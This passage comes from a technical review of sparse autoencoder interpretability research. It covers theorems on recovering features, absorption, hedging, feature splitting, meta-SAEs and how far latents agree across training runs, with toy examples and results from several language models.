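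Cui and colleagues proved that the SAE recovers the true features as $S$ approaches 1, provided that it has enough latents and no two feature directions have a positive dot product. If it has exactly as many latents as there are features, the optimum is also unique, apart from the order of the latents. In this limit, almost every input with an active feature has only one, so the SAE rarely has to separate features that are active together. This condition is much stronger than ordinary sparsity. With 1,000 independent features that are each active on 0.1% of inputs, about 42% of the inputs with any active feature have two or more.

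Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow several features at once and do not assume that their number is known. Their conditions for $n$ features are:

- each activation is a non-negative combination of at most $s$ features, where $s$ does not grow with $n$;
- each feature has a substantial average strength when it is present;
- for any two features, the share of one's occurrences that also contain the other is far below $1/\sqrt n$;
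- the cosine similarity between any two directions approaches zero as the problem grows.

Under these conditions there is a minimal set of features. Any other decomposition that meets them must have approximately the same directions, or split some of them into several. This comes close to what researchers would like "the correct features" to mean. But the theorem applies only to decompositions that meet the conditions, so one whose features often occur together could still reconstruct the data just as well.

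The limit on joint occurrence is also strict. With 65,536 features, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.39%, so if one feature represented Arabic script, any other could be present in only a tiny fraction of Arabic text. The limit also matters outside the proof, at least for the training method that Chen and colleagues propose. In a simulation with 256 features, where $1/\sqrt n$ is 6.25%, the share of features that their SAE recovered fell sharply as joint occurrence approached that value.

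That method adjusts each latent's bias to control how often it fires. Chen and colleagues proved that a simplified version recovers every feature, with high probability, when the feature directions are random and the SAE is wide enough. For one of their simulated settings, with 384 features and three equally strong ones active at a time, their formula requires roughly 384 million latents, though they ran the experiment with 1,024. They attribute the gap to the proof's simplifying assumption that latents learn independently. In actual training, once one latent has learned a feature, the others are less likely to learn it.

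### What training and encoders can miss

Even if the best solution is correct, training may not reach it. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) studies this for SAEs, transcoders and related methods together. Shi and colleagues describe the resulting optimisation problem as piecewise biconvex. As long as the same latents stay active on each input, the loss is convex in the decoder with the encoder fixed, and convex in the encoder with the decoder fixed. It isn't convex in both together, and its formula changes whenever the set of active latents changes.

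Tang and colleagues give an example with two features and two latents, only one of which can fire at a time. If the first latent responds more strongly than the second to both features, the second never fires. The first latent's best direction is then a compromise between the two features. Small changes to the weights don't make the second latent fire, so gradient descent stays at this solution, even though another has lower loss. The same analysis gives a reason why restarting latents that have stopped firing helps.

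Reaching the lowest loss doesn't guarantee that an SAE recovers the true features either. Tang and colleagues show that, for extremely sparse features, a solution is optimal to leading order if and only if it perfectly reconstructs each feature when that feature occurs alone. This doesn't require a separate latent for each feature. If the true features are $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ above, an SAE with ReLU and only two working latents, for $d_1$ and $d_2$, reconstructs all three perfectly. A sparsity penalty would favor adding a latent for $d_3$, but the loss in this theorem measures only reconstruction.

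An encoder can also fail to find a sparse code even when that code is unique. Suppose every input is a positive multiple of $d_1$, $d_2$ or $d_3$, so each has a unique one-term code. The third latent should fire on $(t, t)$ and stay off on $(t, 0)$ and $(0, t)$, for every positive $t$. A ReLU latent fires when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ is positive. It stays off on every $(t, 0)$ only if $w_1 \le 0$ and $b \le 0$, and on every $(0, t)$ only if $w_2 \le 0$ as well. The sum then can't be positive on $(t, t)$, so the latent doesn't fire there either.

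A TopK SAE with one active latent avoids this problem because it keeps only the latent with the largest dot product. The three dot products for $(t, t)$ are $t$, $t$ and $1.41t$, so it keeps the third latent. When several overlapping directions are active, though, the largest dot products don't always correspond to the active directions.

Nelson and colleagues tried an encoder that repeats its calculation five times, feeding the previous answer back in through a learned matrix so that active latents can suppress others. They used it in a TopK SAE that they also changed in two other ways. They allowed latents to have negative strengths, and they added a penalty that pushed latents likely to interact toward nearly perpendicular directions. To test this design, they trained pairs of SAEs from different random starting points, matched the latents between them, and divided the number active in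 both by the number active in either. The table shows the effect of changing only the encoder.

| Data | Error, one step | Error, five steps | Overlap, one step | Overlap, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random directions | 0.318 | 0.001 | 0.487 | 0.997 |
| Synthetic, clustered directions | 0.319 | 0.040 | 0.497 | 0.873 |
| Pythia-160M (language model) | 0.179 | 0.148 | 0.526 | 0.375 |
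| DINOv2 (vision model) | 0.237 | 0.191 | 0.585 | 0.356 |

The new encoder works very well on synthetic data. On real activations it also reduces the reconstruction error, but the active latents in the two SAEs match less closely, so better reconstruction did not bring the SAEs closer to a unique decomposition. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is optimisation, because the encoder is clearly flexible enough.

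### Conditions that researchers can measure

Most of these theorems make assumptions about the true features, which nobody can check without already knowing what those features are. Nelson and colleagues looked for a condition that they could measure in a trained SAE. When reconstruction is imperfect, a large spark is not enough, because columns that are *nearly* dependent let very different codes give nearly the same vector. The usual remedy is the restricted isometry property,

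$$(1 - \delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1 + \delta)\|z\|^2,$$

for every $k$-sparse $z$. If $\delta$ is small, any small set of directions is close to perpendicular. There are far too many sets to check, so Nelson and colleagues require the property only for sets of latents that are active on pairs of inputs from the actual data.

They proved that if two SAEs satisfy this weaker condition, reconstruct almost every input to within an error $\varepsilon$, and use their latents in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths, then their dictionaries and codes nearly match, apart from the order and signs of the latents. The remaining differences shrink to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. When Nelson and colleagues formalised the argument in the proof checker Lean, with help from GPT-6 Astra, they found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak and replaced it.

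The codes need to match as well as the dictionaries. Nelson and colleagues also showed that two SAEs can have identical dictionaries, reconstruct equally well and still activate different latents. Their construction puts four directions in one plane, so vectors in the plane have more than one two-term code, as $(2, 1)$ did.

To estimate how well the condition holds, they took sets of 80 latents, computed the matrix of dot products between their directions, and averaged the squared distance of its eigenvalues from 1. Perpendicular directions would score zero. On Pythia-160M, a standard TopK SAE scored 0.183, and one with negative strengths and the new penalty scored 0.114. However, the theorem needs a bound on the worst eigenvalue, and the average can be small even when one eigenvalue is far from 1. An exact dependence among the 80 directions would be enough to destroy uniqueness, but the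 zero eigenvalue it produces adds only about 0.0125 to the score.

The reconstruction errors in the table are also well above zero for both real models. So the theorem helps explain what could make SAEs more stable, but it doesn't prove that these SAEs have found a unique decomposition. Nelson and colleagues also don't claim that SAEs meeting their condition recover the true features.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet under the standard loss with an L1 penalty, without assuming anything about where the data came from. For a pair of latents, let $c$ be the cosine similarity between their directions, and let $m$ be the average strength of the second latent, which is sometimes off. At a local optimum, $m(1 - c)$ must lie between the lowest and highest strengths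 that the second latent takes while the first is off. Independent sparse latents easily meet this condition. If the second latent fires only when the first does, the pair violates the condition unless the two directions are identical, which is how Dorrell explains feature splitting and absorption.

Dorrell tested this on an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and found no violations in 14 million pairs of latents. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed other layers, French or German Wikipedia, or computer code. These results are good evidence that the theory describes real SAEs on their training data, even though it assumes an idealised encoder. They are much weaker evidence that the dictionary is the best one, because Dorrell's conditions are necessary for an optimum but not sufficient.

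The theory also shows that the optimal dictionary depends on how many latents we allow. The penalty is smaller when one latent points straight at a data point than when two latents share it, as they would for a point between Tuesday and Wednesday on the weekday circle. With enough latents, one optimal solution gives every data point its own direction, which confirms the observation Smith credited to Leo Gao. A narrower dictionary can do equally well only if many data points lie on the same rays from the SAE's bias vector, or so close to the bias that they need no latent. For most data, then, we can't find the true number of features by enlarging the dictionary until the loss stops improving.

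The recovery theorems assume a finite list of directions, but some structures found in real networks, such as the weekday circles and the character-count curve, are continuous. The uniform toy circle that Engels and colleagues used had no unique dictionary to recover. Shi and colleagues point out that a recovery theorem applies to real activations only if its assumptions hold there, or if someone proves that it tolerates their violation.

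### Whether the network uses the unique code

Even if all the assumptions hold and a layer's activations have exactly one sparse decomposition, the network might not use that decomposition, because these theorems depend only on the activations and not on the weights that read them. For example, a layer's activations might always have the form $(t, 0)$ or $(0, t)$. The only dictionary with two directions and one-term codes is then $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. One network might read the two coordinates separately, while another reads only their sum and so gives the same output for $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$. An SAE trained on this layer would find the same two features in both networks, although the second network doesn't distinguish them.

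The sparse structure may also come from the data rather than from anything the network has learned. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which researchers compressed small patches of natural images to half their size with a random matrix, then learned a sparse dictionary for the compressed vectors. The dictionary's directions looked like noise, but correlating the codes with the original patches recovered the small striped patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images. The random matrix had learned nothing about images, so the patterns must come from the images themselves. In the same way, an SAE could recover stable features from a layer that only passes on the structure of its input.

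A defender of SAEs could reply that a trained network has limited capacity, so it should mostly preserve the information it needs. This is plausible, and experiments such as switching off the Arabic latent support it in particular cases. But it is a claim about training, and no uniqueness theorem for sparse codes implies it, so we need interventions to test it.

Other theorems do identify directions from what a function computes. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Liu (2026) on functions of the form $\sum_i \sigma_i(\langle v_i, x\rangle)$, in which each term depends on the input $x$ only through its component along one direction $v_i$. Under certain conditions, an algorithm that can choose inputs and observe the noisy outputs can recover the directions the function uses, even if there are more of them than dimensions. An SAE has less information, because it receives only the activations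 that occur in its training data.

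## Why the sparsest decomposition can be the wrong one

Most recovery theorems fix the size of the dictionary in advance. In practice nobody knows how many features a network has, so researchers have to choose the number of latents. If they allow more latents than the network has features, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may find a description of the activations that is sparser than the network's own. We can see how by inventing a network whose features we know.

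### Coloured shapes

Suppose every input is a triangle, square or circle, coloured red, green or blue. The network has six features, one for each colour and each shape, and it represents them with six perpendicular directions of length one. Its activation vector for a red triangle is

$$x = d_{\text{red}} + d_{\text{triangle}}.$$

A dictionary of these six directions rebuilds every input perfectly with two strengths of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. A dictionary of nine directions, one for each combination, such as $(d_{\text{red}} + d_{\text{triangle}})/\sqrt2$, also rebuilds every input perfectly, but with one strength of $\sqrt2$, so the penalty is 1.41. The nine directions have a lower penalty and fewer active latents, although the network has no unit for red triangles. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), citing Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), also uses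 a "red triangle" latent to illustrate this problem.

A local code gives each combination its own unit, while a compositional code activates a separate unit for each part. The gap between their penalties widens as inputs gain more properties. If the shapes also came in three sizes, nine property directions would have a penalty of 3, while 27 combination directions would have a penalty of 1.73. A measure that also penalized dictionary size, such as description length, could rank the two codes differently.

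The two codes also differ on new inputs. If the training data had contained no red triangles, the six property directions would still reconstruct a red triangle's vector exactly. With non-negative strengths, the best approximation from the eight remaining combination directions would use the other two red shapes and the other two triangles in equal amounts, and would miss a third of the vector's squared length.

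Only nine different inputs exist, so the nine combination directions give every data point its own latent, as in the optimal solution Dorrell describes for very wide dictionaries. No dictionary can rebuild the data perfectly with a lower penalty, because the lengths of vectors that sum to a data point must total at least the length of that data point.

The example is artificial because the strengths never vary. If a red triangle could have a colour strength of 1 and a shape strength of 0.5, no single one of the nine directions could represent it, because each contains equal amounts of colour and shape. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. If every combination of $K$ features occurs, with sufficiently varied strengths, then no well-behaved dictionary can rebuild every activation exactly with fewer than $K$ latents at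 a time. A well-behaved dictionary with fewer directions than the true one must sometimes use at least $2K$ latents.

But this theorem counts active latents, whereas the L1 penalty adds up their strengths. A dictionary with all fifteen directions could rebuild the uneven red triangle from the red-triangle direction at 0.71 and the red direction at 0.5. This description uses two latents, as does the one with the two property directions, but its penalty is 1.21 instead of 1.5.

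A latent for a combination can also take the place of one for a real feature. Suppose an SAE has six property latents and one spare, and its penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.4. Using the spare latent for a missing feature that is perpendicular to the others and has a strength of 1 lowers the loss by 0.64 per occurrence, while using it for red triangles lowers the loss by 0.19 per occurrence. Using it for red triangles therefore lowers the total loss more if they are more than about 3.3 times as common as the missing feature.

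To use fewer active latents this way, the SAE has to keep its "red" and "triangle" latents off whenever the red-triangle latent is on, so the "red" latent no longer means "red".

### Absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied such gaps in cases where one feature implies another. The word "short" starts with S, so a "short" feature (the child) never occurs without a "starts with S" feature (the parent).

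Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be perpendicular directions of length one for the parent and the child. The activation is $u_1$ with probability $p_{10}$, $u_1 + u_2$ with probability $p_{11}$, and otherwise zero. Consider an SAE without biases whose encoder rows $e_i$ and decoder directions $d_i$ are

$$e_1 = u_1 - \delta u_2, \quad e_2 = u_2, \qquad d_1 = u_1, \quad d_2 = u_2 + \delta u_1.$$

The number $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). When only the parent is present, the strengths are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is $u_1$. When both are present, the strengths are $1 - \delta$ and 1, and the decoder returns

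$$(1-\delta)u_1 + (u_2 + \delta u_1) = u_1 + u_2.$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, but the average penalty is

$$p_{10} + (2 - \delta)\,p_{11}.$$

The penalty falls from $p_{10} + 2p_{11}$ without absorption to $p_{10} + p_{11}$ with full absorption, when the parent's latent is inactive whenever the child is present. If the parent occurs on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, the penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.25. Most SAEs keep $d_2$ at length one, which makes the penalty with full absorption 0.27, still less than 0.30.

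Shi and colleagues point out that this argument compares only the solutions in one family, so it doesn't prove that the best possible SAE absorbs. But absorption appeared when Chanin and his co-authors trained a small SAE on four perpendicular features with these frequencies. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the first latent stopped firing on inputs that had both, and the second latent's direction became a mixture of the two features' directions. Since the features' directions were perpendicular, absorption doesn't require superposition.

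The effect doesn't require a strict hierarchy either. When the parent was absent from 5% of the child's occurrences, the parent's latent still fired on inputs containing both, but at a strength of 0.67 instead of 1.

To look for absorption in a real model, the researchers prompted Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, for the first letter of a word. They trained linear probes to recognise each letter from the activations at the word's token, then searched publicly released SAEs for latents that did the same. One latent at layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean firing on all S words and nothing else. But it did not fire on "short", where a latent for variants of that word fired instead.

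The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main S latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off sharply lowered the model's score for S relative to the other letters, and no other latent had a comparable effect. When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent, switching it off had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the "short" latent carried information in place of the main S latent, where a reader would expect to find it.

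Chanin and colleagues counted a case as absorption if the latents for a letter were inactive, the probe still detected the letter, and one other latent aligned with the probe had by far the largest effect. Average rates reached about 35% in the Gemma SAEs and were higher in wider and sparser ones. They also found absorption in SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They think their measure underestimates absorption because it misses cases in which several latents together encode the letter. But they chose its thresholds by hand and did not estimate its false-positive rate, and all of this evidence comes from one spelling task.

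Absorption can make a latent unreliable as a detector. If an SAE had a separate latent for cheating in exams, its general deception latent might not fire on those cases, and the texts on which the general latent fires most strongly would not reveal these misses.

### Dictionaries that are too narrow

A narrower dictionary has less room for specific latents, but it creates a different problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features. This mixing, which they call hedging, comes from the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty.

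We can use the same parent and child, with frequencies of 25% and 5%, but allow only one latent, with the same direction in its encoder and decoder and no biases. If the latent points exactly along the parent's direction, it misses the child's contribution on 5% of inputs, so the average squared error is 0.05. The error is lowest, at 0.038, when the latent tilts about 13° towards the child. The latent the researchers trained on these features also tilted towards the child, with a child component about a quarter the size of its parent component.

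A higher sparsity penalty doesn't correct this mixing, because the child never occurs without the parent, so the tilted latent fires no more often than an accurate one. If the two features merely tend to occur together, a high enough penalty can prevent the mixing. If they tend not to occur together, the latent acquires a *negative* amount of the second feature, and raising the penalty again doesn't help.

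To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked whether the old latents' directions had shifted along the new latents' directions. If the old latents had contained parts of features that lacked their own latents, those parts should have moved into the new latents. The shifts were much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but even SAEs with 65,536 latents showed larger shifts than would be expected with random directions.

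Shi and colleagues note that whether a mixed latent is a mistake depends on the network, because a network short of space can itself merge features that occur together. An SAE that reproduced the merged feature would then be describing the network correctly.

Changing the width therefore reduces one error but increases the other. Matryoshka SAEs must also reconstruct the activation using only their first few latents. They have less absorption, but those first latents form a very narrow dictionary and hedge more. The method in *C²R* (2026) gave the best absorption results of the designs the paper compared, over five training runs on Gemma 2 2B. Its latents also overlapped less than those of standard and Matryoshka SAEs, but this is an improvement only if the network's own features are close to perpendicular.

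### Two clusters and a thousand latents

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which extra latents lower the loss even though the data has no hierarchy and no combinations. Each activation vector has 100 dimensions and is either $\mu$ or $-\mu$, with equal probability, plus independent noise of variance 1 in every dimension. $\mu$ has length 2, which is enough to tell the two clusters apart more than 95% of the time.

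The obvious description has two latents, one pointing at each cluster. Makelov and his co-authors compared the best two-latent SAE with one whose 1,000 directions they drew at random from a scaled copy of the same distribution. They tuned the scale for each penalty weight but did not train the directions. The random SAE had a lower total loss at every penalty weight up to about 7. Above that, the two-latent SAE was active on fewer than 2% of inputs. More training data would not reverse this result, because they estimated the loss on unlimited data. When they trained SAEs with many latents, those SAEs also used many of them.

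The noise explains much of this. The average squared length of an activation is 104, and only 4 comes from $\mu$. Two latents on a single line can't reconstruct the noise perpendicular to that line, which contributes 99, while a thousand directions can reconstruct some of it. So the SAE is using its latents to reconstruct this random-looking variation. That is an error if the network ignores the variation, but not if the network uses it to store something.

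Makelov and colleagues also found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The model needs to represent whether the unrepeated name came first or second, which is a yes-or-no property. SAEs trained on activations from this task split that property into ten or more latents with no clear meaning, each active on a small group of sentences. The latents were more similar across random seeds and training sets than expected by chance, so overfitting alone can't account for the splitting. The yes-or-no property might not belong to the best sparse description of the model's activity, so the researchers do not conclude that the SAEs failed.

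### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues had already seen one latent become several as they enlarged their dictionaries, which they call feature splitting. For example, their SAE with 512 latents had one for text in base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Their SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

At first the researchers could not see why there were three latents. One responds mainly to letters and another to digits. The digit latent gives less support to another digit as the next token, probably because the tokeniser would have merged neighbouring digits into one token. The third turned out to respond to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Together, the three cover roughly what the single latent covered, and they reflect real differences that nobody had been looking for.

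In another example, a latent for the word "the" in mathematical writing raises the scores of general words such as "denominator" and "theorem" as the next token. Larger dictionaries have separate latents for "the" in machine learning (which raises the scores of "dataset" and "classifier"), in abstract algebra and topology ("quotient" and "subgroup"), and in the physics of gravitation and fields ("Lagrangian" and "spacetime"). The splits don't form a neat tree, because latents can merge as well as divide from one dictionary to the next.

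Bricken and his co-authors conjecture that there is an ideal set of very specific features, which an SAE with unlimited latents would find. The network packs similar features close together because they have similar effects on its output, and a small dictionary summarises each cluster with one latent. If so, choosing exactly the right number of latents matters less, because a small dictionary describes the same features as a large one, in less detail.

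On the rival reading, the specific latents are combinations, like the red triangle. A latent for "the" in topology would be the sum of a "the" direction and a "topology" direction, and the SAE would learn it because one active latent has a lower penalty than two. The resemblance between split latents doesn't show which reading is right. If the "the", "topology" and "physics" directions are perpendicular and equally strong, the combined latents for "the" in topology and "the" in physics have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because both include the "the" direction.

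Peng and colleagues support a version of the rival reading and derive a prediction from it. Suppose a network has features for pets, dogs and cats. An SAE with one latent for these features learns roughly "pet". With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can learn all three features. The general latent should therefore disappear at medium SAE widths and return at large ones.

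They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with up to 131,072 latents. The table shows how often the most general latent for text starting with "a" in one of the models fired for each of four two-letter beginnings.

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
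| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The largest SAE also had a separate latent for each of the four beginnings. Its latents for beginnings with "a" were almost perpendicular, with a median cosine similarity of 0.008, compared with 0.144 in an SAE a quarter of the size. That fits better with the idea that split latents share an ingredient than with the idea that the true features are tightly clustered.

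However, the larger SAEs could also use more latents at a time. When Peng and his co-authors let the smaller SAEs use just as many, the dip in the middle disappeared. They suggest that splitting may result mainly from forcing the code to be too sparse. This might also explain why absorption in Gemma was worse in SAEs with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, although nobody has shown that it does. The evidence so far comes from embedding models, and Peng and his co-authors suggest testing the residual stream next.

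### Animals and their attributes

In the coloured-shapes example, the network had one correct set of features, but the SAE learned a different set. Some interpretability researchers raise the more basic objection that a network might use two sets of features that no single dictionary can represent together.

Suppose a network represents 1,000 animals using 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. Each attribute has a direction, and each animal's vector is a weighted sum of the attribute directions. Some of the network's circuits read the attributes, for example to determine whether an animal would fit in a car, and others read which animal it is, for example to retrieve the fact that elephants live in herds.

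With just two attributes, suppose "large" is $(1, 0)$, "grey" is $(0, 1)$ and "elephant" is $(0.8, 0.6)$. When the input is an elephant, the activation is $(0.8, 0.6)$. The circuits take dot products and read 0.8 for "large", 0.6 for "grey" and 1 for "elephant". A dictionary with all three directions can't use those three numbers as its strengths, because the result would be

$$0.8\,(1,0) + 0.6\,(0,1) + 1\,(0.8, 0.6) = (1.6, 1.2),$$

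which is twice the actual activation. It has to leave something out.

The sparsity penalty determines which latents the SAE learns. Using "elephant" alone has a penalty of 1, compared with 1.4 for the two attributes. With 50 equally strong attributes, the penalties would be 1 and 7.1. The SAE therefore learns a latent for each animal, and any attribute latents it has are inactive even though the network uses the attributes. A dictionary containing only the 50 attributes would also reconstruct every animal, but it would have no latent for "elephant".

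A defender of SAEs could reply that a real network may give each animal a label direction that isn't made of attributes, in which case a dictionary of 1,050 directions could work. The objection to SAEs applies only where the animal vectors lie entirely within the space of the attributes, and a thought experiment can't establish how often that happens. But the example shows that two definitions of a feature can conflict. "Elephant" and "large" are both features here if a feature is whatever a decoder can read, but they can't both be present at full strength if features are parts whose contributions add up to the activation.

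### When combined units are useful

A computation sometimes requires a combination of properties, so a combined latent is not always an artefact. Suppose a later layer must output 1 for red triangles and 0 for everything else. No weighted sum of the six property strengths can do this. For any choice of weights, the scores for a red triangle and a blue square have the same sum as the scores for a red square and a blue triangle, but the task requires the first sum to be 1 and the second to be 0. With nine combination latents, the layer needs only one nonzero weight, on the red-triangle latent.

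The latents for "the" may be a real example. In Bricken et al.'s one-layer model, the MLP neurons feed almost directly into the scores for the next token. If the effect of "the" in topology text on those scores differs from the sum of the separate effects of "the" and topology, something in the MLP layer must already respond to the combination.

Their lists of favoured tokens suggest this but don't prove it. A "the" latent that favoured nouns and a topology latent that favoured topological terms would together favour topological nouns, so separate latents could also produce sharp predictions. To test this, we would have to compare the combined effect with the sum of the separate effects.

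A combined latent can be useful even when the network has no unit for the combination. Chanin et al. found separate latents for words starting with a capital "L" and a lower-case "l", and they don't regard this as a problem, because both are easy to identify and a researcher might want either the pair or a single latent. Researchers can still trace a circuit through features that an SAE has split, as long as they can find all the pieces. Bricken et al. suggest using coarse dictionaries to find categories of behaviour and finer ones to study the details, as they did with base64.

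Giving each combination its own latent requires more latents and more connections. A later unit that detects red needs one connection from a "red" latent but three from the combination latents, and a researcher has to notice that those three belong together. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, 10,000 combination latents would replace 200 property latents, and the unit that detects red would need 100 connections instead of one.

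## Whether separate runs find the same units

If a network has one correct set of features, a good method should find that set every time. Researchers can test this by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the random numbers that training starts from, and comparing the results.

Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers from different random seeds, trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each, and ran both on the same text. For each latent in one SAE, they found the latent in the other whose activation correlated most strongly with its own. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the networks' neurons the same way. They took this as evidence that features are universal, meaning that different networks learn the same ones, and that SAE latents are not just quirks of one model.

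A correlation of 0.72 means that one latent's strength predicts only about half the variance in its partner's. The comparison also favours latents slightly, because there were more latents than neurons to choose a best match from. A bigger worry is that latents could match because the two networks learned from the same text and the two SAEs had the same sparsity penalty. If both networks had six features, for three colours and three shapes, and both SAEs learned a latent for each of the nine combinations instead, the latents would match perfectly without being either network's features.

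### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues kept the network fixed and changed the size of the SAE. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, doubling the number of latents each time from 768 to 98,304. To be canonical units, the latents would have to be complete and atomic (indivisible) as well as unique.

To test completeness, they moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which they call stitching. This is possible because a reconstruction is a sum of separate contributions, one from each active latent. The procedure has three steps:

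1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find the most similar direction in the smaller one.
2. If the cosine similarity is below 0.7, treat the latent as novel and add it to the smaller SAE.
3. If it is higher, the smaller SAE already has much of the same information, and adding the latent would count that information twice. Instead, remove the similar latents from the smaller SAE and put the larger SAE's versions in their place.

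The threshold came from adding latents one at a time. Latents below 0.7 tended to reduce the reconstruction error, and those above 0.7 tended to increase it. For two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, the threshold was closer to 0.4.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smallest SAE have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Where this latent fires, the smallest SAE's squared error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rises only from 2.23 to 2.52. Adding all 657 latents to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%.

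So the smallest SAE was leaving something out, not just describing the same information more coarsely. Whether the missing latents are features of the network is less certain, because even randomly chosen directions lowered the loss in the two-cluster example from Makelov and colleagues.

Some latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one and looked like combinations of them. Leask and colleagues tested this with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on another SAE's directions instead of a network's activations. In the coloured-shapes example, the direction for red triangles is $(d_{\text{red}} + d_{\text{triangle}})/\sqrt2$, so a meta-SAE with a latent for each property could reconstruct it as 0.71 of "red" plus 0.71 of "triangle".

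The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents for 49,152 directions and used about four to represent each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It split a latent for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which suggests that large SAEs partly recombine what small ones find.

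The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions, so its pieces left out nearly half of what distinguishes one latent from another. That remainder could be noise or what makes Einstein different from other famous German scientists. Shi and colleagues point out that the meta-SAE reconstructs weights, and that nobody tested its pieces on activations or with interventions. We could replace the Einstein direction with the sum of its pieces while the network runs, and check whether the network still outputs facts specific to Einstein. If it didn't, the network would be using something that the pieces leave out.

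Even a perfect decomposition of a latent wouldn't settle whether it counts as a unit. In the earlier thought experiment, the elephant's vector was made entirely of attributes, yet some circuits used "elephant" as a unit. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, accepts that representing Einstein may be a good use of a latent even though that latent can be decomposed. The meta-latents aren't obviously atomic either, because they come from another sparse dictionary whose size someone chose.

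### The same size with a different seed

As a control, Leask and colleagues also compared SAEs of the same size. Among pairs with 3,072 latents, 94% of the latents in one SAE had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity above 0.7. This suggests that the units depend on the size of the SAE but hardly at all on the seed.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found much less agreement. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. They paired the latents one to one to maximize the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if pairing by encoder direction and pairing by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at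 least 0.7 in each case.

SAEs trained in separate runs on the same Pythia layer shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Training more SAEs only slowly increased the proportion of latents with a match. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of these orphans looked sensible. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automated test scored that description 0.865 out of 1. Yet the latent's partner in the other SAE was almost unrelated to it. Paulo and Belrose concluded that we should treat an SAE's latents as a useful way of dividing up activation space rather than a universal list of the features a model uses.

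Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, think this is too pessimistic. They want researchers to report agreement between runs routinely, because without it nobody can reuse the labels from one SAE in another, or tell whether a circuit built from latents would survive retraining. For two dictionaries with $n$ directions each, $a_i$ and $b_j$, their score is

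$$\frac1n \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos\big(a_i, b_{\pi(i)}\big)\right|,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. A score of 1 means that the dictionaries are the same apart from order, scale and sign.

TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M scored about 0.80. The conflict with the 42% is smaller than it appears, because an average includes partial matches. Three pairs with similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55 average 0.80, but only two would pass a threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues also chose each SAE type's training settings to maximise this score, so 0.80 is closer to the best achievable score than to a typical one.

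Common latents matched their partners much more closely than rare ones did. Latents that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens averaged a similarity of 0.51, while the group that fired most often averaged 0.96. Similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. A language model rated the descriptions of closely matched pairs 8.3 out of 10 for similarity, and those of the worst-matched pairs 1.7.

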